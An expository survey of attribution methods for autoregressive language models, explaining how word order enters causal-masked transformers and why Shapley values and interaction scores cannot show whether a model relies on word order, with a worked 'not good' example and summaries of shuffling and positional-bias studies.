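# Order-sensitive attribution methods for autoregressive language models

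## What does an attribution score measure, and where does order enter?

An attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For a language model, the parts are tokens (words and word pieces), and the set of scores is called an attribution. If a model classifies the review "not good" as negative, an attribution gives "not" and "good" one score each. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, mentions typical uses such as finding out whether an invented claim in a summary came from the source document, or which part of a prompt triggered a harmful answer. Attribution is part of interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, place input attribution alongside data attribution,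 which links a model's behaviour to examples in its training data.

Researchers designed most attribution methods for inputs with a fixed set of features, such as a patient record with an age, a weight and a blood pressure. The order of those features doesn't matter, but swapping two words can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, object that earlier work on text treats sequences as tabular data. Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, argue that existing methods therefore mix up the effect of a feature's value with the effect of its position. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add that most techniques come from work on encoders, which read a text in both directions at once, while the models that now generate text mostly work from left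 to right.

### How a language model reads and writes

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The model first converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The layers of the network then transform these vectors. From the last token's final vector, the model computes a logit, an unbounded score, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

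An autoregressive model writes by repeating this step. Suppose it picks "all". It appends the word to the text, reads the longer text, and now gives 0.77 to "the". The probability of the continuation "all the" is the product, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a whole text of n tokens the same multiplication gives

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any joint distribution, so a text could also be factorised from right to left. An autoregressive model, however, is trained to estimate only the left-to-right factors. It estimates how likely "good" is after "not", but does not directly estimate how likely "not" is given that "good" comes next.

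The generated prefix consists of the tokens that the model has already produced and now reads as input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each generation step as a classification over the vocabulary, with the input growing by one token per step. An analyst can therefore apply any attribution method for classifiers to a single step.

### Where order enters the network

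Most current language models are transformers, networks in which positions exchange information only through attention. At each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can attend to. The weight of position j in the average for position i is computed from an attention logit ℓᵢⱼ, which measures how well a query vector at i matches a key vector at j.

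During training the next word is already there in the text, and a model that could look at it would have nothing to predict. A decoder, the left-to-right kind of transformer, therefore applies a causal mask. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it in an earlier draft of the textbook, the mask sets the logit to minus infinity wherever j comes after i, and softmax turns those entries into zeros. The remaining weights are

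αᵢⱼ = exp(ℓᵢⱼ) / [exp(ℓᵢ₁) + … + exp(ℓᵢᵢ)], for j ≤ i.

It follows, by induction over layers, that changing a token cannot alter the representations at earlier positions. The input embedding at position i depends only on the token there and its position. If the vectors at positions 1 to i in one layer depend only on tokens 1 to i, then so do those in the next layer, because it computes the vector at position i from those vectors alone. So the vectors for "not" in "not good" are the same at every layer as in "not bad" or "not a chance". The model can combine "not" and "good" only at "good" or a later position.

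In standard causal attention, the keys and values stored for a token never depend on later tokens. Engineers already rely on this property when they store the keys and values of a long document and reuse them for any question that follows it, and *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) bases the correctness of such reuse on it. An autoregressive model need not have this property. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a variant that keeps updating the keys of earlier tokens with information from later tokens as those tokens arrive. In a standard decoder, tokens after the position where the model makes a prediction have no influence on that prediction, so a nonzero attribution score for one of them would be a mistake.

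The mask settles which tokens a position can see, but a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. Developers therefore usually add a positional encoding, a signal for where each token stands. With learned absolute encoding, the model has a trained vector for position 1, another for position 2 and so on, and adds it to the token's embedding; *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) names BERT and GPT as users of this design. Rotary encoding instead rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position. If R(m) is the rotation at position m, the match between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

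⟨R(m)q, R(n)k⟩ = qᵀR(n − m)k,

which depends on the two positions only through their distance. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, call it the dominant choice in open-source language models.

A decoder can also work without positional encoding. Its initial input is then the token embedding alone, as *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) defines it. With a single layer, such a model is nearly insensitive to order. In both "not very good" and "very not good", attention at the last word averages the same three embeddings with the same weights. A second layer makes the results differ, because the first layer has already mixed "not" into the representation of "very" in the first text but not in the second. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) trains an eight-layer decoder with rotary encoding,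 with ALiBi (another common scheme), and with no encoding at all. Ruscio and colleagues cite earlier work by Haviv and colleagues in which decoders without positional encoding still solved sequence tasks.

The mask also gives rotary models information about absolute position, which their encoding was supposed to leave out. The softmax denominator has more terms at later positions, so the attention weights depend on absolute position even when every logit depends only on distance. Ruscio and colleagues measured traces of absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and found them strongest in the first five positions and about four times weaker in the next seven. They estimated, assuming the sources are additive, that the mask accounted for between 49% (Mistral) and 80% (Qwen) of the effect in the first five positions, and that the rest came from vectors that had acquired positional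 information in earlier layers. An attribution method that deletes the first word of a short text therefore moves every other word one place to the left in the range where absolute position matters most.

### What the scores are scores of

An attribution explains a single number, which may be the logit, probability or log-probability of one token, or, as in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), the summed log-probabilities of a whole answer. This choice can change how the prompt tokens are ranked. On 120 short questions, Nguyen used the same method to explain the same generated tokens, changing only whether the target was the logit, the log-probability or the probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings. A token's log-probability depends on its own logit but also falls when other tokens' logits rise, so an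 input word can strongly affect one measure and barely affect the other.

A contribution is also always measured against a baseline, an uninformative input that stands for absence, such as a mask token or an all-zero embedding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked tokens, have a mask embedding that means "no information at this position". Autoregressive models have no equivalent. For them, a zero embedding or a padding token is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the inputs they were trained on, so we can't assume they process it as a blank.

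In methods that remove tokens, a coalition is a subset of tokens left present while the others are absent. "Not good" has four coalitions: neither word, "not" alone, "good" alone, and both. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ. The value function assigns a model score to each coalition. To define it, the analyst must decide how to represent an absent token, and this choice strongly affects what an attribution measures. The analyst can delete the token, replace it with a mask, or average the model's score over many substitute words. Lu and Datta describe two ways to choose the substitutes. They can be chosen to fit the remaining words, so that "very" appears before "good" far more often than "seventeen" does, or chosen without regard to those words. Fitting the substitutes to the remaining words keeps the text closer to the data, while ignoring those words can show how the model reacts to sequences it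 would rarely receive. Lu and Datta use the second approach because they want to see how the model handles reordered text.

Existing methods fall mostly into three families:

- Perturbation methods remove or replace tokens and record how the score changes; occlusion, which removes one token at a time, and Shapley values, which average over coalitions, are the best-known cases.
- Gradient methods compute how sensitive the score is to small changes in each token's embedding, either at the input itself or, with integrated gradients, along a path from the baseline.
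- Relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until shares of it arrive at the input tokens.

Many of these methods aim at completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input x and its output on the baseline x₀:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x₀).

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the tokens. A method could assign the whole total to the first token of every text and still be complete. People usually care about faithfulness, which is agreement between the scores and what the model does when the scored tokens change. Faithfulness has no single definition, as Nguyen notes, citing earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, so in practice researchers rely on tests. A deletion test removes tokens in order from highest score to lowest and measures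 how quickly the model's output drops. An insertion test starts from an empty input, restores tokens in the same order and measures how quickly the output recovers. Both tests feed the model texts with missing tokens, which can bias the result.

An attribution method can fail completeness and still rank tokens better than chance. Nguyen tested integrated gradients on a model that routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The method failed completeness badly, but its rankings beat random ones for 91% of the predicted tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the completeness error on a given token was a poor predictor of how well the ranking did.

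### Word order, joining order and generation order

This literature uses "order" to mean three different things. One is word order, the order in which tokens appear in the text. In "not good", for example, "not" comes first.

Joining order is the order in which an attribution method switches tokens on, starting from the empty coalition. Two tokens can join in two orders, and ten tokens in 3,628,800. If "good" joins first and "not" second, the model scores the empty text, then "good", then "not good". It does not score "good not", because a token that joins late still takes its original place in the sentence. A method can therefore run through every joining order without changing the word order, so "all permutations" in a description of an attribution method may refer only to joining orders.

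Generation order is the order in which the model produces its output tokens. For an autoregressive model, this matches the word order of the output, but a diffusion language model may finalize the last word of a sentence before the first. The prompt has no generation order because the model did not generate it.

### The running example: "not good"

A model that takes two-word reviews as input is enough to compare methods on the same numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show how to get a sentiment judgement from an ordinary language model by putting a sentence into a prompt that ends in "is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Let the score be the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", so that it runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no leaning either way. Both words of the review come before the predicted token, so the causal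 mask allows either word to affect the prediction.

The example uses two imaginary models and round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Removing a word here means deleting it from the text, with no mask or filler in its place.

| Text | Order-sensitive model | Order-blind model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 0 |
| good | +1 | +1 |
| not good | −1 | −1 |
| good not | +1 | −1 |

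In the order-sensitive model, "not" reverses "good" only when "not" comes first. The order-blind model returns −1 whenever both words are present, in either order. Real systems can resemble the order-blind model. Lu and Datta found that some sentiment models, including BERT, had not properly learned that a negating word must precede the adjective it negates.

The two models agree on "not good" and on every text left after deleting words from it. They differ only on "good not", which is not the input being explained. With the empty text as baseline, the scores from any complete method add up to −1 for both models, so the total does not distinguish them. Which attribution methods, applied to "not good", would still give the two models different scores?

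## How much do language models depend on word order?

Some tasks depend on word order much more than others. If a sentiment model gives every arrangement of a review the same score, as the order-blind model does with "not good" and "good not", order contributes nothing to its output, and an attribution method that ignores order loses nothing. Such a method goes wrong when rearranging the words would change the score.

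A change in word order should sometimes change a model's output. "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money" contain the same words, and a model has to use their order to identify who is in debt. In other cases the answer should stay the same, for example when someone reorders the premises of an argument, the options of a multiple-choice question or a set of search results. A model that gives a different answer after such a change has a fault. An attribution method should reveal the effect of order in both kinds of case.

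### Shuffled sentences and BERT-type models

The first large experiments used BERT and its relatives, which are encoders. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding. They kept only examples that a classifier got right, balanced the two labels so that guessing would score 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. On five of the six two-label tasks, between 76% and 89% of the predictions stayed correct, including 84% for film-review sentiment. On the sixth, CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%.

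Single words explain much of the result on sentiment, because a word like "thrilling" determines the label wherever it appears. Pham and colleagues took reviews whose label stayed the same through five shuffles and scored their words with LIME, an attribution method that masks random sets of words to estimate how much each one matters. They then looked up each review's top-scoring word in a sentiment dictionary. The review was always positive when the dictionary listed that word as positive, and was negative 94% of the time when the word was listed as negative.

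Shuffling the words hardly changed the LIME scores. On four tasks, their average size changed by 0.008, compared with 0.036 on CoLA. But this comparison also used only examples whose predicted label stayed the same through five shuffles, so it left out the texts in which order decided the label. Shuffling overturned 16% of the correct sentiment predictions. An analyst can't tell from a dataset average whether order matters in a particular review, and one containing "not good" may well be an exception.

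*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models could tell if one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither when the words were shuffled. Each sentence pair was randomly rearranged 100 times, with no word left in its original place. For 98.7% of the pairs in the MNLI dataset, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one rearrangement, although its accuracy on intact text was only 90.6%. This measure is generous, because random guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. A more informative result is that RoBERTa kept the correct label on 71% of the rearrangements of pairs it had originally labelled correctly. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order entirely, would have kept it on all of them.

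People found the shuffled text much harder. Two experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 rearranged pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. However, the model's tolerance of shuffling was not built into its architecture. When Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to be unsure about shuffled text, the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled rearrangement fell from 98% to 33%, with no loss of accuracy on normal text.

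In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words during pre-training instead. They trained RoBERTa from scratch on the shuffled sentences, then fine-tuned it on normal text. It scored only 3.3 points lower on average than a model with normal pre-training. Even on PAWS, a paraphrase test built from word swaps, it reached 90%, compared with 94% for the normal model. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model much of the order information it needed. Without fine-tuning, its accuracy at choosing between a singular and a plural verb was 59%, compared with 91% for the normal model and 50% for guessing.

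Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled training text had kept some order. The shuffling happened before the software split words into smaller pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also stayed together by chance. The researchers also tested harder tasks, and on a group that included pronoun puzzles, shuffled pre-training lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. In one such puzzle, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", only the order of the names shows who did the explaining.

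### Shuffled text and decoders

The results on decoders also depend on the task. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models write out their reasoning on a set of problems. They then shuffled this reasoning, gave it back to the same model and forced an immediate answer. The percentages of correct answers on competition mathematics and programming were:

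| Reasoning given to the model | OLMo, maths | GPT-OSS, maths | DeepSeek, maths | OLMo, code | GPT-OSS, code | DeepSeek, code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| None | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, two of the three models did as well with shuffled words as with the original reasoning. According to the abstract, shuffling lines lowered scores by less than half a point, but on code the drop was between 2 and 10 points, and shuffling words severely hurt OLMo's performance.

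This is probably because the reasoning on a mathematics problem usually contains the final number, so the model only has to find it. When Chen and colleagues masked that number wherever it occurred, GPT-OSS fell from 91% to 73%. A program, by contrast, is a long ordered text that a model can't copy from shuffled words. The experiment therefore measures how well models extract an answer from finished reasoning, and doesn't show that they could reason from shuffled premises.

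Word order also affects a model's internal representations. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely two models' representations agree on which sentences are similar. Agreement was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases, but it dropped to 0.22 when one received the original words scrambled. In the first layer, though, scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones, so early representations seem to reflect which words are present more than how they are arranged.

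### Premises, options and documents

The order of premises doesn't affect what follows from them. Yet *Order Matters!* (2024) recounts a 2024 finding by Xinyun Chen and colleagues that language models' accuracy on deduction problems can drop by more than 30% when the premises don't follow the order of the proof. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to left-to-right processing, because a model can't look ahead when it needs a premise that comes later in the prompt.

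Changing the order of premises can help some models and hurt others. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), swapping two premises raised Code Llama 13B from 0% to about 80% on one type of inference but made GPT-4 Turbo worse. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the usual order of the premises significantly reduced human-like fallacies in most of the models tested.

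Newer models are less sensitive to order. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models lists of statements such as "James is in front of Andrew" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Because models sample their answers, Jiang and Zhai first sent the same prompt twice as a control. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, 93.7%. When the premises were reshuffled, agreement was 92.6% and 91.1%. Reordering therefore added only about three or four points of disagreement, and accuracy barely changed. However, the original premises were already in random order, so the test compares two random orders, not a random order with the order of a proof.

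Rewording the statements mattered more than reordering them. When Jiang and Zhai turned every statement around, for example into "Andrew is behind James", agreement with the original prompts fell to about 80%. Written-out reasoning removed most of the problem. On lists of up to 1,024 people, the newer GPT-5.4's agreement between original prompts and versions with reworded and reshuffled premises rose from 79% without reasoning to 99% at high effort.

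A model may represent order even when its answers don't depend on it. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models chains of function values to follow, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, and listed each set of rules in 50 orders. Models with higher accuracy across these orders tended to separate the orders more clearly in their hidden vectors. The rank correlation was 0.86 in the easiest setting and 0.62 in the hardest, where it was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an attribution method that scores hidden vectors could show a large effect of order where a method that scores the answer shows none.

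Reordering answer options or documents can change a model's output, just as reordering premises can. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini whether a son who builds Lego castles or a daughter who designs Lego gardens is smarter. It chose "my son" when that option came first and "my daughter" when the options were swapped. This is a single example, and anyone who saw only one of the answers might have attributed it to gender bias. In larger tests, they swapped two candidate answers to a question and asked the models which one people would prefer. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.53 to 0.50 for GPT-4o and from 0.56 to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini. When the models had to pick the most relevant of several passages, shuffling the passages lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.49 to 0.45.

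### Where the evidence stands in a long text

A model may find a fact at one position in a long input and miss it at another. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the classic result by Liu and colleagues that accuracy follows a U-shape, high when the evidence is near the beginning or end and low when it is in the middle. Large models are usually more accurate when the evidence is near the end than near the beginning. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested one model on 40 questions with 20 documents each and found that accuracy was highest when the relevant document came first. With that document kept first, increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 made almost no difference to accuracy.

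Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved a school mathematics question from the end of a prompt to the middle and filled the rest with other problems and their solutions. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's didn't fall. Three of four newer models stayed within six points of their accuracy with the question at the end. But when the filler consisted of unanswered questions, all four lost 16 to 56 points.

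Those large drops may partly reflect confusion about which question to answer, since the last position can indicate which of many similar questions the user wants answered. In the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the question was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. In 8,000-token prompts, adding a second copy of the question at the end brought all nine models back to within four points of their normal accuracy.

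The U-shape is not universal either. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, most models did worst in the middle of a document on word and paragraph tasks but best there when filling in a missing sentence. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues that found only marginal bias in practical retrieval. To correct attribution scores for position, an analyst therefore has to measure its effect for the model and task in question instead of using one standard curve.

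### Position without positional encodings

A decoder with two or more layers can tell word orders apart without positional encodings. It can also work out absolute position, because the causal mask gives each position a different number of tokens to look at. Suppose a head attends equally to every token it can see. If the first token has a 1 in some coordinate of its vector and all the others have a 0, the average at position i is

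(1 + 0 + … + 0) / i = 1/i,

and later layers can read the position from that number. In an encoder every position averages all n tokens, so the result is 1/n everywhere and shows nothing about position.

Position information can arise without a special first token. If the token vectors are independent and random with variance σ² in each coordinate, the average of the first i vectors has variance σ²/i, which depends on position because it shrinks as i grows.

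*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) found that decoders trained without positional encodings were competitive with standard ones across datasets, model sizes and text lengths. Probes, small models trained on a token's hidden vector, could predict its absolute position. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the model estimates how many tokens come before each one. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models Without Positional Embeddings* (2023) shows that a probe can recover position even from an untrained decoder with random, frozen weights and random input vectors, and that it does better as the number of layers grows.

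By contrast, an encoder that Sinha and colleagues trained without positional encodings scored 57% on the word-swap test PAWS, the same as a network fine-tuned from random weights. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from that encoder's vectors which of two words came first, and it did no better than chance.

*NVIDIA Nemotron Parse 1.1* (2025) describes a released document-reading model whose decoder has no positional embeddings and relies on the mask for information about word order. Switching off a decoder's positional encodings and recording how the output changes therefore captures only part of the effect of order, because the mask still provides some of that information.

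## Do Shapley values ignore word order?

Shapley values average over every order in which the input tokens can be added, but the tokens keep their positions in the text regardless of when they are added. Swapping two words in the text can therefore change their Shapley values. However, an analyst can't tell from the values for a single text whether the model used its word order.

### The average over joining orders

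The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a team earns among its players. In attribution the players are tokens and the earnings are the model's score. If N is the set of n tokens in a text and v is the value function, token i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the change in the score when i joins S. The first bracket is a weight. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the formula to share credit among language models that work together, derives the weight by adding the players one at a time. Of the n! joining orders, it is the fraction in which the members of S come before i and all the others come after. A token's Shapley value is therefore the average, over all joining orders, of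 the change in the score at the moment the token joins.

Implementations handle missing words differently. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) replaces each missing word with a padding token, so the other words keep both their order and their position numbers. If the analyst deletes the missing words instead, the others stay in order but some move to earlier positions.

An exact calculation requires scoring all 2ⁿ coalitions, over a million for 20 tokens. Researchers therefore usually draw joining orders at random and average the contributions. Each order requires n + 1 scores and gives one contribution per token. If a token's contribution has variance σ² across joining orders, the standard error after M independent draws is σ/√M, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. The contributions within one joining order always add up to v(N) − v(∅), because the scores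 in between cancel, so sampled values have the right total even after a single draw. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the sample was large enough.

The case for this formula is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅). This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two tokens that contribute equally to every coalition receive equal values.
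- Null player: a token that never changes the score receives zero.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each token's value is the sum of its values for those two.

*llmSHAP* (2025) uses the same formula and the first three of these properties to explain language models. None of the four axioms involves word order, because v assigns scores to sets, which are unordered. Word order enters only when the analyst turns a set of tokens back into a text for the model. The axioms justify one way of dividing the coalitions' scores, but not the choice of texts used to compute them.

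### The values for "not good"

The order-sensitive model in the running example gives 0 to the empty text and to "not", +1 to "good" and −1 to "not good". If "not" joins first, it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the score by 1. If "good" joins first, it raises the score by 1, and "not" then lowers it by 2. The averages are

φ(not) = ½(0) + ½(−2) = −1 and φ(good) = ½(−1) + ½(+1) = 0.

For "good not", the only new number is the score of the full text, which is now +1. "Not" contributes nothing in either joining order, and "good" contributes +1 in both. The order-blind model gives −1 to both texts, so its values don't change:

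| Text explained | Model | Value of "not" | Value of "good" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not good | order-sensitive | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| not good | order-blind | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| good not | order-sensitive | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| good not | order-blind | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The values for the order-sensitive model respond to word order, but the first two rows are identical. An analyst who explains only "not good" would correctly conclude that "not" made the review negative in both models, but wouldn't learn whether "not" had to come first. For any text, a method that only removes words gives two models the same scores if they agree on every coalition, however differently they treat other arrangements. Explaining "good not" as well would reveal the difference, but the model's outputs for the two phrases, −1 and +1, already show it without Shapley values.

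Lu and Datta demonstrated the problem with trained networks. They generated sequences of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 200 and trained one model on each of three tasks: detecting whether a sequence began with a repeated symbol, whether it had two equal symbols side by side anywhere, and whether any symbol occurred twice. They then explained 1,000 sequences of the form 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, for which all three answers are yes. The Shapley values were identical for the three models, with equal credit for the first two symbols and none for the rest. The values therefore didn't show whether the equal symbols had to be at the start, had to be neighbours, or only had to be present. In Lu and Datta's terms, ordinary Shapley values treat every token's position as fixed, so position gets no credit.

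### Scores for pairs of words

The value of 0 for "good" is also a poor summary of what the word does, because it averages a contribution of +1 with one of −1. An interaction index gives a score to a pair of tokens instead. For a two-word text it is

v(not good) − v(not) − v(good) + v(∅) = −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2.

If the two words' effects added up, the result would be 0. The −2 means that their combined effect on the score is 2 lower than the sum of their separate effects. In longer texts, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index takes a weighted average of this difference over coalitions of the other tokens.

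The order-blind model has the same four scores, so its interaction is also −2. Pair scores can show that two words interact, but not whether their order matters.

This limits what we can conclude from the recent work on interactions in autoregressive models. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2, a decoder, with BERT on text cut to 20 tokens. They measured the size of each interaction relative to the size of the model's full output, ignoring its sign. In both models, two tokens interacted less the further apart they were and the further they were from the token being predicted.

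They then tested whether interactions follow grammar. They measured grammatical closeness by counting the links between two words in a dependency tree, a diagram of which word depends on which. In GPT-2, grammatically closer words interacted more strongly when both kinds of positional distance were held fixed. The statistically significant correlations were all negative but small, between about −0.05 and −0.09, and even −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. BERT's ranged from −0.09 to +0.04. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, cut the texts at 50 tokens and reported instead that BERT's interactions followed syntax more closely than GPT-2's. The contrast between the two kinds of model may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

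The results on idioms were more consistent. In both models, words interacted more strongly within a fixed expression than elsewhere. The effect was larger for idioms such as "close call" than for phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meanings. So the interactions seem to reflect meaning as well as how often words occur together.

A model that ignores word order could produce all of these patterns. If it had learned that "kick" and "bucket" have a special meaning together, the two words would interact strongly wherever they appeared. Its interactions would probably also weaken with distance, because writers tend to put related words close together. To find out whether word order matters, researchers would have to give the model the same words in a different order.

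*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) takes a more controlled approach. It trains models to perfect accuracy on artificial languages with known grammars, then checks which interaction methods recover the rules. Some methods do, but only under specific configurations.

### Unnatural coalitions and the choice of substitutes

Most coalitions of a long text are fragments that nobody would write. These fragments are out-of-distribution inputs, so Shapley values partly reflect how the model responds to them. The same problem arises where word order plays no role. For example, a medical model may never have been trained on a patient record without an age. The problem is more serious for text because a missing word can break the grammar that connects the others.

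One reply is to use substitutes that fit the remaining words. Researchers call this the conditional value function, and the choice that disregards the remaining words the interventional one. But the conditional version can credit words that the model ignores. Suppose a model returns 1 if the second word of a review is "good" and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that "good" is the second word in 10% of all two-word reviews and in 60% of those that start with "very". The values for "very good" are then:

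| Value function | v(∅) | v(very) | v(good) | v(very good) | Value of "very" | Value of "good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Conditional | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The conditional version gives "very" a value of 0.25 because "very" makes "good" a more likely substitute, even though the model does not use the first word. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) cites two earlier works showing that conditional Shapley values can give large scores to completely irrelevant features. The interventional version avoids this error, so it suits an analyst who wants to explain the model's mechanism rather than patterns in the data.

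Word order does cause trouble when the analyst wants an autoregressive model to supply its own fitting substitutes. With "good" present and the first word missing, the conditional version needs the probability of each possible first word w given that "good" comes next, which a left-to-right model doesn't estimate directly. The analyst has to compute it with Bayes' rule:

P(w | good next) = P(w) P(good | w) / Σ P(u) P(good | u),

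where the sum runs over every vocabulary entry u. With k missing words and a vocabulary of V tokens, the sum has Vᵏ terms. A model such as BERT can fill gaps directly, but the attribution then depends on a second model.

Neither value function distinguishes the two running models in practice. Random substitutes could turn the empty coalition into "good not", but if each token is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, this happens about once in 2.5 billion pairs.

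### Do Shapley values need an additive model?

People often read a token's score as how much the output will fall if they remove the token. This is correct for an additive model, whose output is the sum of one weight per token. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers can't represent such models, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

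The proof uses a text that repeats one word. Attention averages vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same regardless of their number. The outputs for "perfect" and "perfect perfect" are therefore equal, while an additive model would count the word twice. The same argument applies to each further layer. The proof leaves out positional encodings. These could in principle distinguish the two lengths, but Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't use them to undo the softmax.

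Their experiments used ordinary models with positional encodings. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts in which every word had a fixed weight, and tested them on repetitions of "perfect", whose weight was 1.5. The outputs hardly changed as the word was repeated. The Shapley values for BERT and GPT-2 were above 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. A simple fully connected network learned to sum the weights well, and its Shapley values were close to 1.5.

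The Shapley values for the transformers are still correct, because the formula divides up the score of any value function, additive or not. Suppose a model returns 3 for any number of repetitions of "perfect" and 0 for the empty text. Each word then receives 3 in a one-word text, 1 in a three-word text and 0.5 in a six-word text. These values correctly divide the model's output, even though the model has failed to learn the rule of 1.5 per word.

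The objection does refute the common reading of the scores, which is that a word's value is the change in output caused by removing it. In "not good", the value of "not" is −1, but removing it changes the output by 2, from −1 to +1. The value of "good" is 0, but removing it changes the output by 1.

Leemann and colleagues propose to replace the single score with two. Their Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM) gives each token t a value v(t) and an importance s(t), and approximates the model's log-odds by a weighted average:

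F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

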